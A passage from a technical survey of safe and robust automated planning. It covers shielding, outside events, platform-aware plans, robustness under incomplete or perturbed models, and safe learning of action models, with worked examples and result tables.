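| Growing the region step by step | 12 |
| Searching for one small policy, with settings tuned by hand for each problem | 11 |
| Searching for one small policy, with the same settings throughout | 4 |
| Model checking all the supports | 3 |

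One rock-collecting problem had only 816 states but about 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports. The algorithm found a policy for the start state in under 4 minutes and finished growing the region in under 13. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) looks for a subset of the winning supports that the agent will almost surely reach from any of the others, so it also avoids computing every winning support.

Ignoring the probabilities can make a shield too strict. If a camera can mistake any position for any other, however rarely, no observation removes a state from the support, and there may be no action that is safe in every state in the support. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found support-based shields too conservative to be usable in some problems of this kind. Their own shield gives up certainty so that the agent can act. For each state, it lists the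 actions that would be acceptable if the agent could see that state. It then permits an action if, under every belief consistent with what the agent has seen, the probability that the action is on the true state's list is at least a chosen threshold β.

### Outside events

Uncertainty can also come from events the agent doesn't cause, such as a cleaner mopping the hall around a robot. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) study agents whose own actions are reliable but whose surroundings can change between actions. They call a state safe if no sequence of events alone could turn it into a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. For example, a state is unsafe if an underwater vehicle is where a passing ship might hit it.

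Their agent plans a route with a limit on the number of unsafe actions in a row and commits only to stretches that end in a safe state whatever events occur. To check a stretch, it tracks the facts that events might have made true or false by each step. It assumes that an event can happen if its preconditions *might* hold, and relies on a fact only if no event could have made it false. This check can reject a stretch that would have worked, but it never accepts one that might fail. If no stretch passes, the agent looks for a detour to the next safe state on its route and waits if it finds none.

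Chrpa and colleagues ran this agent 100 times on each of 12 problems, six with the underwater vehicle and six in which a character crosses platforms that shrink and vanish. The agent succeeded in every run. An agent that replanned whenever its next action was impossible succeeded in 49 to 98 runs per vehicle problem and 1 to 24 per platform problem. A planner that looked for strong cyclic policies solved only one of the 12 problems within half an hour, because so many combinations of events can follow each action.

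The method needs an expert to describe the safe states in advance, and those states have to be close together. For example, an agent using it can't cross three shrinking platforms in a row. It waits indefinitely in a safe state, so it survives but doesn't reach its goal. A strong cyclic policy can cross them by waiting on a platform for the right moment and stepping back if the platform gets too small.

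### One plan for every behaviour of the platform

A planner usually works with a simplified model and leaves the details to the machine that carries out the plan, known as the platform. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) models the platform separately, as an automaton with clocks that can make internal moves between commands. The aim is to find a single timed plan that achieves the goal in the planner's model and is executable and safe under every behaviour of the platform. A plan is executable if the platform, having accepted all the earlier commands, can always accept the next one at its scheduled time. It is safe if the platform can't enter a bad state before the plan ends.

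In their factory example, a process has to include two work steps of 20 time units each. The planner's model doesn't mention that a component heats up during a work step. It needs 10 units of time to cool before the next step, or 2 if the plan includes a cooldown action. If the process runs for more than 50 units, the platform may enter a bad state. Panjkovic and colleagues compare three plans:

| Plan | Executable | Safe |
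|---|---|---|
| Work from 1 to 21 and from 22 to 42 | no, the component may still be hot at 22 | – |
| Work from 1 to 21 and from 32 to 52, end the process at 55 | yes | no, it passes the deadline |
| Use the cooldown action between the two work steps | yes | yes |

All three are valid in the planner's model. Waiting for the component to cool makes the plan executable, but the delay makes it unsafe, so the planner can't settle executability before considering safety.

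Panjkovic and colleagues tried two ways of finding such plans. The first encodes the whole problem as a single logical formula. The second has an ordinary planner propose an order of actions, then checks whether any timing of them works on the platform. If none does, it finds the shortest opening sequence of actions that fails under every timing and has the planner avoid that sequence. The second method solved 130 test problems, and the first solved 87. Both examine platform behaviours only up to a length the designer sets, so the guarantee holds only if that limit is high enough.

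## Fixed plans under incomplete or perturbed models

Every test so far has relied on a model that lists everything that could stop an action, but no model of a real action is that complete. McCarthy's *Circumscription* calls this the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A modeller can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy imagines an obstinate puzzle-solver who objects to a plan to row people across because the boat might leak, and then because a sea monster might swallow it.

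STRIPS avoids the problem by treating the listed preconditions as complete. McCarthy instead uses a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If a leak is later added to those facts, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. With either approach, a plan is executable only relative to a particular list of obstacles.

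*Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) shows that assuming as few obstacles as possible can also fail. In its example, a car won't start if there is a potato in its tail pipe, and the plan is to put a potato in the tail pipe and then start the engine. Either the potato goes in and the engine can't start, or something mysterious keeps the potato out and the engine starts. Both outcomes have one blocked action, so counting blocked actions can't single out the first outcome as the sensible one. Thielscher solves this by treating "blocked" as a fact that is false at the start by default but that actions can make true. The theory also allows for "miraculous" failures, which remain unexplained after the agent has ruled out every obstacle it knows of.

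### Model gaps and bad luck

Retrying a failed action can help if it failed by chance, but not if it failed because of a precondition missing from the model. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose gripper may have an internal fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. Every attempt to lift a heavy ball will fail if the gripper has the fault and succeed if it doesn't.

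In the unreliable-lift example, having enough battery for three attempts raised the probability of a safe delivery from 0.9 to 0.999. Suppose instead that the lift is reliable, but the designer thinks there is a 0.1 probability that it opens only for a staff badge, which the robot doesn't have. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9, and allowing three doesn't increase it.

### Incomplete models and their completions

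A modeller often knows where a model is incomplete. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, let the modeller state which actions have incomplete descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues build on this by listing each action's possible preconditions, add effects and delete effects alongside its known ones. Each possible entry has a weight between 0 and 1 (1/2 by default), which is the modeller's estimate of the probability that the entry is real.

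A completion is an ordinary model in which every uncertain entry has been settled one way or the other. With K uncertain entries there are 2ᴷ completions, and the framework assumes that exactly one of them is the true model. If the entries are independent, the probability Pr(D) of a completion D is the product of the weights of the entries that are real in D and of (1 − weight) for the rest. The robustness of a plan π is

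R(π) = the sum of Pr(D) over all completions D in which π reaches the goal.

Nguyen and colleagues call a plan valid if it reaches the goal in at least one completion of the model. This is close to "optimistic" in the earlier terminology, and they consider it too weak to indicate much about a plan's quality.

The example has three atoms and two actions. Only p₂ is true at the start, the goal is p₃, and the plan is a₁ followed by a₂.

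- a₁ adds p₂ and p₃. It may need p₁.
- a₂ needs p₂. It may add p₃ and may delete p₁.

The three uncertain entries give eight completions. Whether the plan works in each completion depends on what happens when an action's preconditions are false. Under generous execution, the action changes nothing and the plan continues, whereas under strict execution the plan fails at that point.

| Completion | a₁ needs p₁ | a₂ adds p₃ | a₂ deletes p₁ | Generous | Strict |
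|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | succeeds | fails |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | fails | fails |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails | fails |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| 6 | no | yes | no | succeeds | succeeds |
| 7 | no | no | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| 8 | no | no | no | succeeds | succeeds |

In completions 5 to 8, a₁ makes p₃ true, and a₂ cannot delete it. In completions 1 to 4, a₁ needs p₁, which is false. Strict execution stops there, but generous execution continues to a₂, which is applicable because p₂ was true from the start, and the plan succeeds if a₂ adds p₃.

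With equal weights, each completion has probability 1/8, so the robustness is 6/8 = 3/4 under generous execution and 4/8 = 1/2 under strict execution. If the modeller gives a₁'s possible precondition a weight of 0.9, completions 1 to 4 have probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 each and completions 5 to 8 have 0.025 each. The generous robustness is then 2 × 0.225 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.55, and the strict robustness is 4 × 0.025 = 0.10.

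Strict robustness is the probability that the plan is valid in the usual sense. Generous robustness also counts completions 1 and 2, where the plan reaches the goal even though the agent can never perform the plan's first action. Nguyen (2014) points out in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* that generous robustness can therefore be higher than strict robustness but never lower.

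These figures depend on which possible preconditions the modeller lists and on the assumption that they are independent. If three possible preconditions with weight 0.1 all come from one manual that may be out of date, the probability that none is real could be as high as 0.9, whereas the independence assumption gives 0.9³, or about 0.73. An obstacle that nobody listed doesn't affect the figure, so a robustness of 1 doesn't rule out failure. McCarthy objected to handling the qualification problem with probabilities for a similar reason: people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of sea monsters, let alone given them a probability.

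### Carrying on after a failed action

Nguyen and colleagues chose generous execution so that a planner could make a plan more robust by adding backup actions. They tested this on a delivery problem where robots load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. For each manufacturer, there is a 0.7 probability that none of its robots can lift heavy containers, so a backup robot can help only if it comes from a different manufacturer. With m manufacturers, the best possible robustness is 1 − 0.7ᵐ. The planner found a 32-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3 for one manufacturer, and a 66-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.8 for five.

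Strict execution would make these backups useless. If loading requires the container to be on the ground, the second robot's action is inapplicable whenever the first robot has succeeded, and if the first robot fails, the plan has already ended. The plan with a backup would therefore have a strict robustness of 0, even though it is the better plan.

Skipping a failed action is harmless here because the attempt leaves the container where it was and no later action depends on it for safety. Skipping can do harm in Weld and Etzioni's example, where a disk-cleaning agent copies a file to tape before deleting it. If the tape drive has an unlisted, unmet requirement, the copy fails, but generous execution continues to the deletion and destroys the only copy. This counts as a success in the plan's robustness because disk use still falls below 90%, while strict execution counts as a failure even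 though it saves the file. Making "a copy exists" a precondition of the deletion would protect the file under either rule.

Stopping a plan partway can be dangerous too. Suppose the cave diver from the planning competition can't take the photo because the camera is faulty. Generous execution skips the photo and brings the diver back to the surface. Strict execution ends the plan while the diver is still underwater, so someone has to find a new plan quickly. Both runs miss the goal, so they count the same toward robustness.

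Generous execution is particularly risky if the designer has written safety limits as preconditions. It then predicts that a robot ordered into the wet corridor will stay where it is, because the move's precondition is false. This is correct only if the robot's controller checks that precondition before each move. Even when an action is physically impossible, it may be wrong to assume that nothing changes, since a failed attempt may use battery or leave a load half lifted.

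### Computing robustness

Running a plan in one completion is quick, but there are 2ᴷ completions. Nguyen proves that computing robustness is #P-complete under both rules, even if every weight is 1/2. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. #P-complete problems are the hardest in this class and are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

The proof turns a logical formula such as (x or y) and (y or z) into a plan. Each variable becomes an action that has no preconditions and may add an atom p. For each clause, the plan includes the actions for its two variables, followed by an action that requires p, deletes it and adds one of the goal atoms. A completion specifies which variable actions add p, and it corresponds to the assignment that makes exactly those variables true. The plan reaches the goal in exactly the completions whose assignments satisfy the formula.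 Five of the eight assignments satisfy the example formula, so the plan's robustness is 5/8. Computing robustness therefore also gives the number of satisfying assignments, and counting these is #P-complete for formulas of this kind.

This result concerns exact values. A designer can estimate robustness to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, by running the plan in ten thousand randomly drawn completions, however large K is. The task is harder for a planner because it has to compare many partial plans during its search.

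### Failure explanations

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFault, a planner that tracks the ways each partial plan could fail. It assumes the best case, in which every possible add effect is real and no possible precondition or possible delete effect is. It then labels each action and each atom with a logical formula describing the completions of the domain in which the action would fail or the atom would be false. DeFault uses strict execution, so an action's label includes every way an earlier action could have failed.

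In their example, p and q are true at the start, the goal is g, and the plan is a, b, c.

| Action | Needs | May need | Adds | May add | Deletes | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | p, q | r | – | r | – | p |
| b | p | – | r | – | p | q |
| c | r | q | g | – | – | – |

According to the label for the whole plan, the plan fails if a needs r, if a deletes p, or if b deletes q and c needs q. Whether a adds r makes no difference, since b adds it. The plan succeeds in 6 of the 32 completions.

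The explanation also shows that removing a would improve the plan. Two of the three ways to fail involve a, which contributes nothing that b and c need. Without a, the plan fails only if b deletes q and c needs q, so it succeeds in 24 completions. Generous execution would largely hide the problem with including a, because the three-action plan succeeds in 22 completions under that rule.

Counting failing completions takes a lot of computation, so DeFault can count diagnoses instead. A diagnosis is a minimal set of uncertain entries that makes the plan fail. This plan has two diagnoses with one entry and one with two. A one-entry diagnosis makes the plan fail in half of all completions and a two-entry diagnosis in a quarter, so DeFault ranks plans first by how few one-entry diagnoses they have.

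Weber and Bryce tested several versions on problems with up to ten thousand uncertain entries. In one domain, for example, a troll under a bridge might take all the agent's treasure.

| Version of DeFault | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ignores the gaps in the model | 1,751 |
| Counts diagnoses of up to 1, 2 or 3 entries | 1,075, 1,081 and 1,056 |
| Counts failing completions exactly | 1,005 |

The versions that reasoned about the gaps found better plans but solved far fewer problems. Compared with the plan from the version that ignored the gaps, the plan from the version that counted only one-entry diagnoses worked in more completions 629 times and in fewer 155 times. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) later described PISA, a planner guided by upper and lower bounds on robustness. PISA beat DeFault on both plan quality and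 speed in most of the domains tested.

Weber and Bryce switch to the generous assumption when their agent, Goalie, carries out a plan. If an action changes the state, Goalie rules out every possible precondition that was false at the time. It readily tries actions that might fail, because it has no other way to learn about them. This is reasonable for an agent exploring a grid, but not for one whose mistakes do lasting damage.

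### Perturbed start states

A model can also have the right preconditions and effects but the wrong numbers. Percassi and colleagues test a fixed plan against such errors by varying some of the numerical variables in the start state. They treat physical constants as variables too, so a wrong estimate of a car's drag counts as a different start state.

The plan's validity region is the set of start states from which it is valid. Its executability region is the set from which it can be executed but misses the goal, and its failure region is the set from which it cannot be executed.

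With 0 to 5 units of battery at the dock, the original hospital robot's lift plan has a failure region of 0 to 3 units, a validity region of 4 and 5, and an empty executability region. The short plan "hall, lift" has a failure region of 0 and 1 and an executability region of 2 to 5.

If the failure region is empty, Percassi and colleagues call the plan execution-invariant. A whole task is execution-invariant if there is some set of relevant numerical variables whose variation never makes an executable plan inexecutable. Execution invariance depends on how the designer wrote the model. Deleting the battery precondition from the robot's moves would make every plan execution-invariant with respect to the battery, but a real robot would still stop when its battery ran out.

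Robustness here is the probability that a random start state falls in the validity region. Percassi and colleagues estimate it by running the plan from N sampled start states and counting the successes, S. They assume beforehand that every robustness value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so after the test robustness has a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1, which gives a 95% interval. If a plan succeeds in all 90 trials, the interval runs from about 0.97 to 1.

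Their introductory example is a car that has to stop between 99 and 101 units from its starting point. A slow plan takes 25 time units and a fast one 17. Both work if the estimates of drag and acceleration are exact. The table gives the intervals when both estimates may be off by up to a given percentage.

| Largest error | Slow plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
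| 5% | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The car can always accelerate or brake, so both plans are executable from every start state. But with errors of up to 10%, the slow plan misses the goal about nine times in ten. The fast plan does worse because drag acts only above a certain speed in the model, so a wrong drag estimate affects that plan more.

Near misses are often good enough, so Percassi and colleagues also measure the probability that the final state is within distance B of the goal. They search for the smallest B that gives a robustness of 0.9.

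This was tested on traffic signals along a road corridor in Yorkshire, using 90 scenarios based on sensor data from weekday mornings in early 2022. The planner chooses the signal settings, and the number of cars on each road never appears in a precondition, so the plans are execution-invariant. For the exact goal, robustness varied considerably between plans made for different days. Reaching a robustness of 0.9 required a tolerance of about 20% when robustness was taken as the lower end of the interval, and usually about 5% when it was taken as the most likely value.

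The other test was a simulation of Baxter, a two-armed robot, bending a jointed object into shape. Percassi and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 15 degrees to the ten angles that describe the object's starting position, and ran ten plans on 1,000 such positions. Robustness for the exact goal was only about 0.3 at best, and some plans needed a tolerance of several radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), summed over five angles, to reach 0.9. Percassi and colleagues still conclude that the plans tend to be robust. Since the errors did not come from a real robot, the results show how the method works but don't measure Baxter's reliability.

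A tolerance can also loosen a safety limit. The traffic goal sets a minimum number of cars that must pass along each road in the corridor, and it caps the number leaving at the far end to avoid clogging the neighbouring area. The distance measure adds up violations of both requirements, so a plan may pass the relaxed test even if it exceeds the cap. A designer who treats the cap as a hard limit has to exclude it from the tolerance.

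The three regions reflect safety only if the goal or the preconditions include it. Suppose the hospital robot starts at the dock with either 4 or 5 units, each with probability 1/2. The lift plan is valid from both starts, so its robustness is 1, but a robot that starts with 4 units arrives with an empty battery and breaks a safety limit. The designer could add "at least 1 unit" to the goal, which moves the 4-unit start to the executability region, or require 2 units before each move, which moves that start to the failure region. Either change lowers the robustness to 1/2, which is the probability that the plan is safe.

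## Action models learned from examples

A program can learn a whole action model from records of past actions. Unlike an incomplete model that a modeller has annotated by hand, the learned model has no annotations marking where it may be wrong.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a program learns the hospital robot's moves from recorded runs. It can go wrong in three ways:

| Error | What the planner concludes | What happens |
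|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition: the model omits that a move needs 1 unit of battery | The lift route works from the dock with 3 units | The robot stops on the landing with an empty battery |
| Surplus precondition: the model requires a full tray to enter the lift | A robot with an empty tray can't reach the ward safely | The robot stays at the dock, though it could have made the trip |
| Wrong effect: the model predicts that the last move uses no battery | From the dock with 4 units, the robot arrives with 1 | The robot arrives with 0 and breaks a safety limit |

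The wrong effect is the hardest of these errors to notice because the robot still completes the plan and reaches the ward. The planner checked the battery limit against a predicted state that never occurred. If the error were about the robot's position instead, the robot could complete every step and finish in the wrong place.

A wrongly learned effect can also stop a plan midway by making a later action's precondition appear true when it is false. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) reports such an error by PlanMiner, a learner that offers no safety guarantee. In an air travel domain, refuelling fills the tank to capacity, but PlanMiner learned that it adds the full capacity to the fuel already there. A plane with a 100-unit tank and 40 units left would then seem to have 140 after refuelling, so a plan could include flights that need more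 fuel than the tank holds.

### Keeping everything that held

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) consider agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient. Their learner therefore never experiments and uses only records of successful runs, which include the complete state before and after every action.

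A state here gives each variable a value, such as "place = hall". If the records show action a leading from s to s′, then every precondition of a was true in s, and anything that changed between s and s′ is an effect of a. Over all the recorded uses of a, this gives

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s,

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′.

For each action, the learner treats as preconditions all the facts that held every time the agent performed it, and as effects only the changes observed.

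Suppose the hospital has records of three deliveries that start from the dock with 5 units of battery. As in plain STRIPS, each battery level has its own copy of every move, so all three records include the action "hall to lift with 4 units". The model also has variables for the tray, a window in the hall and the light in the lift.

| Run | State before the move | Changes | Preconditions kept so far |
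|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall, 4 units, tray full, window open, light on | now in the lift with 3 units | all five |
| 2 | hall, 4 units, tray empty, window open, light on | the same | hall, 4 units, window open, light on |
| 3 | hall, 4 units, tray empty, window shut, light on | the same | hall, 4 units, light on |

The records don't show how the light relates to the move. The robot's camera may need it, entering the lift may switch it on, or it may be irrelevant. Keeping "light on" as a precondition makes the model's prediction correct in all three cases, because the model allows the move only when the light is already on. However, the robot then can't plan a trip through a dark lift.

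### Why plans carry over to the real domain

A learned model M′ is safe with respect to the real model M if, whenever M′ permits an action in a state, M also permits it in that state and both models give the same next state.

The learned model meets the first condition because its preconditions include all the real ones. The second condition also holds for every variable x. If the learned model has an effect on x, that change was recorded, so the effect is real. If it has none, x never changed when the agent performed a. The real action may still set x to a value v, but only if x already equalled v before every recorded use. In that case the learner has kept "x = v" as a precondition, so setting x to v changes nothing.

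It follows by induction that any plan executable in the learned model can also be executed in reality, where it visits the same states. Let ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ be executable from s₀ in the learned model, with the trace s₀, …, sₙ. The real run also starts in s₀. If it has reached sᵢ₋₁, the learned model permits aᵢ there, so the agent can really perform aᵢ and ends up in sᵢ.

The goal and the safety limits are conditions on this trace. A plan that is valid in the learned model is also valid in the real domain, and it respects the same limits on the modelled variables in both. This includes limits on the history of a run, such as using the lift only once. If the planner finds a safe plan for reaching the ward in the learned model, the ward is therefore safely reachable in the real domain.

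A trap state in the learned model may not be a trap for the real robot, because the records may cover that state poorly. For example, the learned model has no way to reach the ward from the dock with 5 units and the lift light off, although the real robot may well have one.

### How many examples are enough

Stern and Juba also bound the number of recorded runs that the learner needs. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values that any variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will solve at least a fraction 1 − ε of new solvable tasks if the number of runs m satisfies

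m ≥ (2 ln d) · (|A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ)).

This assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The proof works because the records are likely to correct any error that would often matter. If an action appears in a run with probability at least ε/(2|A|), the probability that it is absent from all m recorded runs is at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))ᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. Similarly, an unnecessary precondition that would block many plans is unlikely to remain, because a single recorded run that violates it is enough to remove it.

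The hospital robot can make 12 moves between neighbouring places, each from 5 battery levels, so it has 60 actions. With 5 variables of up to 6 values, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 35,000 runs. That is a lot for a building with six places, and three runs were enough to learn the usual delivery, but the bound has to cover every possible distribution of tasks.

Even when a good learner finds no plan for a task, one may exist. Suppose the learner solves 90% of solvable tasks, and 90% of all tasks are solvable. It then fails on 19% of all tasks, which are the 10% that are unsolvable and another 9% that are solvable. When it finds no plan, there is therefore a 47% chance that one exists.

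### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only limits that the designer can state using the model's variables. If no variable records noise, the model can't show that a night delivery wakes the patients, even though the robot will visit the states the planner predicted.

A hidden precondition is a more serious problem. If the lift shuts down during fire drills but the records have no variable for drills, the learner can't keep "no drill" as a precondition. The model then permits the move during a drill, and execution stops in the hall. Stern and Juba exclude this case by assuming that the records show everything relevant.

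They also assume the records contain no errors. If a sensor once reports "dock" when the robot is really in the hall, the learner drops "place = hall" from the preconditions of "hall to lift with 4 units". In the model, the robot can then move directly to the lift from anywhere in the building, and no later record can restore the precondition.

Other learners accept incomplete records but give a different guarantee. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) presents SIFT+, which learns from sequences of actions without any states. In a delivery domain, it can learn from records that name the destination of each move and the object of each pick-up but give no details for a drop. From these records, it infers that the agent is in one place at a time and holds at most one object.

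If the real domain meets certain conditions, there is a set of traces from which SIFT+ learns an equivalent model, meaning one that accepts and rejects the same action sequences. One condition is that the agent can always return to the state it started in. The hospital robot can't, because its battery only drains. However, Gösgens and colleagues found that their method also works in some domains that fail this condition.

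This kind of equivalence is about executability. The learner invents its own facts to describe the hidden states, so a designer who wants to forbid the wet corridor must first find out which invented fact, if any, represents being in it. A related algorithm, SYNTH+, also accepts records in which some facts are visible, and a designer can state limits on those facts directly.

### Precision and recall

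Researchers measure errors in preconditions by testing a learned model on many pairs of states and actions:

- **precision** is the share of the pairs permitted by the model in which the action is really applicable;
- **recall** is the share of the really applicable pairs that the model permits.

Missing preconditions lower precision, and extra ones lower recall. A safe model always has a precision of 1, and a model that permits no actions has a recall of 0.

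*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) compares a sound model, which allows only correct transitions, with a complete model, which allows every correct transition and often some false ones. The complete model generally did better early in learning and the sound model later. A plan in the sound model proves that a goal is reachable. If the complete model has no plan for a goal, the goal is unreachable, because any real plan would also work in the complete model.

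These scores should be based on a model's behaviour, because comparing its text with the original can mislead. Mordoch and colleagues tested learning algorithms in a Minecraft domain where the goal was to make a pogo stick. The algorithms added the precondition "has no pogo stick yet" to every action, because every recorded action took place before the agent had one. None of the real actions has a precondition of this type, so the textual precision was 0, even though the extra precondition does no harm until the agent has reached its goal.

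### Numeric variables

The model learned from the three deliveries allows the move from hall to lift only when the battery holds exactly 4 units. Mordoch and colleagues' learner, N-SAM, instead treats the battery level as a number. For each recorded use of an action, it plots the numeric values just beforehand as a point. The action's precondition is the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. N-SAM finds the effects by linear regression.

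If the records show the robot entering the lift with 4, 6 and 9 units, N-SAM learns the precondition 4 ≤ b ≤ 9 and the effect b′ = b − 1. The learned model allows the robot to enter with 7 units, although the records contain no such case. It forbids entry with 12 units because the records don't rule out an upper limit below 12.

The hull is safe if the real preconditions are linear inequalities, because the states that satisfy them form a convex region. That region contains all the recorded points, so it also contains their hull. Safety also requires that the effects be linear and that the computation have no rounding errors.

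With n numeric variables, N-SAM can use an action only if the records contain at least n + 1 suitably different observations of it. An improved version, N-SAM*, keeps every action that appears in the records at least once. In a farming example with three variables, an action that moves workers between farms is recorded three times. N-SAM discards the action, while N-SAM* permits it anywhere in the triangle between the three points. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can permit more from the same data, because for any point outside the triangle, some model consistent with the records forbids the action there.

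If a precondition can compare two variables, as in x ≤ y, no safe learner can guarantee that a fixed number of examples will be enough to solve most tasks. The strongest preconditions known to allow such a guarantee set separate bounds on each variable.

In experiments on ten domains, safety often reduced recall substantially. In a domain about counters, N-SAM had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.64 after 80 runs, while PlanMiner had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1. In a warehouse domain, the safe learners' recall never exceeded 0.36, but PlanMiner had perfect precision and recall after two runs. PlanMiner did much worse in the farming domain, where its precision was 0.57 and it failed to learn that a farm needs at least one worker before a worker can leave it.

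### Effects that depend on circumstances

Some actions have effects only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If a learner's records contain no such patients, it can't tell whether the medicine would harm them.

The paper's learner, Conditional-SAM, lists every condition that might trigger each possible effect and removes those inconsistent with the records. It permits the action only if all the remaining possibilities would lead to the same outcome, or if the effect already holds. Suppose an action can make a fact true, and the records leave both p and q as possible triggers. The model then permits the action when p and q are both true, when both are false, or when the fact is already true.

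The paper states that a safe model would never permit the medicine for a patient with the rare blood type. This doesn't follow from the paper's definition of safety, which requires only correct predictions. Once the records include the reaction, a safe model may permit the medicine and correctly predict the harm.

Conditional-SAM requires an upper limit, n, on the number of facts in a trigger. For a fixed n, the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to |A||F|ⁿ⁺¹, where |A| is the number of actions and |F| is the number of facts. The paper proves that every safe learner has the same growth in the number of runs it needs.

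In tests on six domains, planners using the learned models solved every problem in three of them. They solved 25% in CityCar, a road-building domain, 16% in Briefcase and none in Nurikabe, a tile puzzle. In CityCar and Briefcase, the learned preconditions were so complicated that the planners ran out of time or memory. Surplus preconditions don't explain these results, because recall was at least 0.99 in both domains. In CityCar, the planners solved more problems when the learner had seen only one run, because that run didn't include the complicated action, destroying a road.

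### Learning with a neural network

In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) train a neural network, DIAS, on records that give the full state but only the name of each action, such as "move", without the objects involved. DIAS must infer those objects as well as the action's preconditions and effects. Its training favours few effects and as many preconditions as the data allow, much like Stern and Juba's method, but DIAS offers no guarantee.

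Reiter and colleagues score the next states that a model predicts, so one measure covers both applicability and effects. A precision below 1 means that a planner may return invalid plans, and a recall below 1 means that it may miss plans that exist. A wrong effect lowers both, because the model predicts a state that doesn't occur and misses the one that does. They trained DIAS ten times on each of 14 domains and tested it on larger problems:

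| Domain | Average precision | Average recall | Runs with precision 1 | Runs with recall 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Logistics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10 | 9 |
| Sokoban | 1.00 | 0.98 | 10 | 2 |
| Hanoi | 0.90 | 1.00 | 9 | 10 |
| Satellite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Satellite with recalibration | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |

The averages can be misleading. Hanoi has the lowest average precision, but nine of its ten models never permitted a false step in the tests, while the tenth was almost always wrong. By contrast, every Satellite model permitted some false steps. If each step of a plan had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a 20-step plan would work only about two times in three. The actual success rate could be lower, because planners look for short plans and a wrongly permitted step can look like a shortcut.

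The failures in Logistics and Sokoban came from training examples that covered too few situations. In the failed Logistics run, DIAS learned that unloading requires the city to have a second location besides its airport, because the training problem always had one. In Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes, random training runs soon got boxes stuck in corners and then covered little else. Adding an action that pulls boxes back out made the domain learnable in every run.

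Noise caused both kinds of precondition error. Reiter and colleagues flipped an average of one to eight randomly chosen facts per transition. With up to four flips, the models for some domains, including Gripper and Miconic, remained sound but often became incomplete. Models for other domains, such as Logistics and Spanner, usually stayed complete but became unsound, probably because the noise made real preconditions look false in a few per cent of cases and DIAS dropped them.

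### Learning by trying actions

An agent can also choose its own examples. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, which keeps many candidate models and tries actions for which their predictions differ. A wrong prediction makes a candidate less probable but doesn't eliminate it, so one bad sensor reading can't rule out a correct model.

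Jewett and colleagues score applicability and effects separately. For effects, precision is the share of predicted changes that occur, and recall is the share of actual changes that the model predicts. They also measure how many test tasks the agent completes using plans from the learned model. This selection of their results, all in per cent, includes OLAM, an earlier learner that can't represent conditional effects:

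| Learner and domain | Applicability precision | Applicability recall | Effect precision | Effect recall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHCAM, CityCar | 100 | 97.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 70 |
| OLAM, Maintenance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 0 |
| Conditional-SAM, Satellite | 100 | 80.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conditional-SAM, Nurikabe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

OLAM's model of aircraft maintenance correctly identified when every action was applicable, but it was useless for planning because it missed most of the actions' effects. Conditional-SAM's Satellite model ruled out a fifth of the applicable actions, but planners could still solve every task with those that remained. Its Nurikabe model made no errors in the test, but planners solved no tasks with it. Jewett and colleagues attribute Conditional-SAM's failures in larger domains to overly restrictive conditions, but the Nurikabe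 model had a recall of 100%, so the other cause they mention, planners timing out on complicated preconditions, is more likely here.

After 100 actions, OHCAM completed at least 96% of tasks in five of the six domains. On a real robot arm with about 5% noise, it solved all 15 test tasks after 250 actions, while Conditional-SAM failed because of the noise. One set of tasks involved wiping plates, where a dirty sponge makes a plate dirtier and wiping a plate with a can on it knocks the can off.

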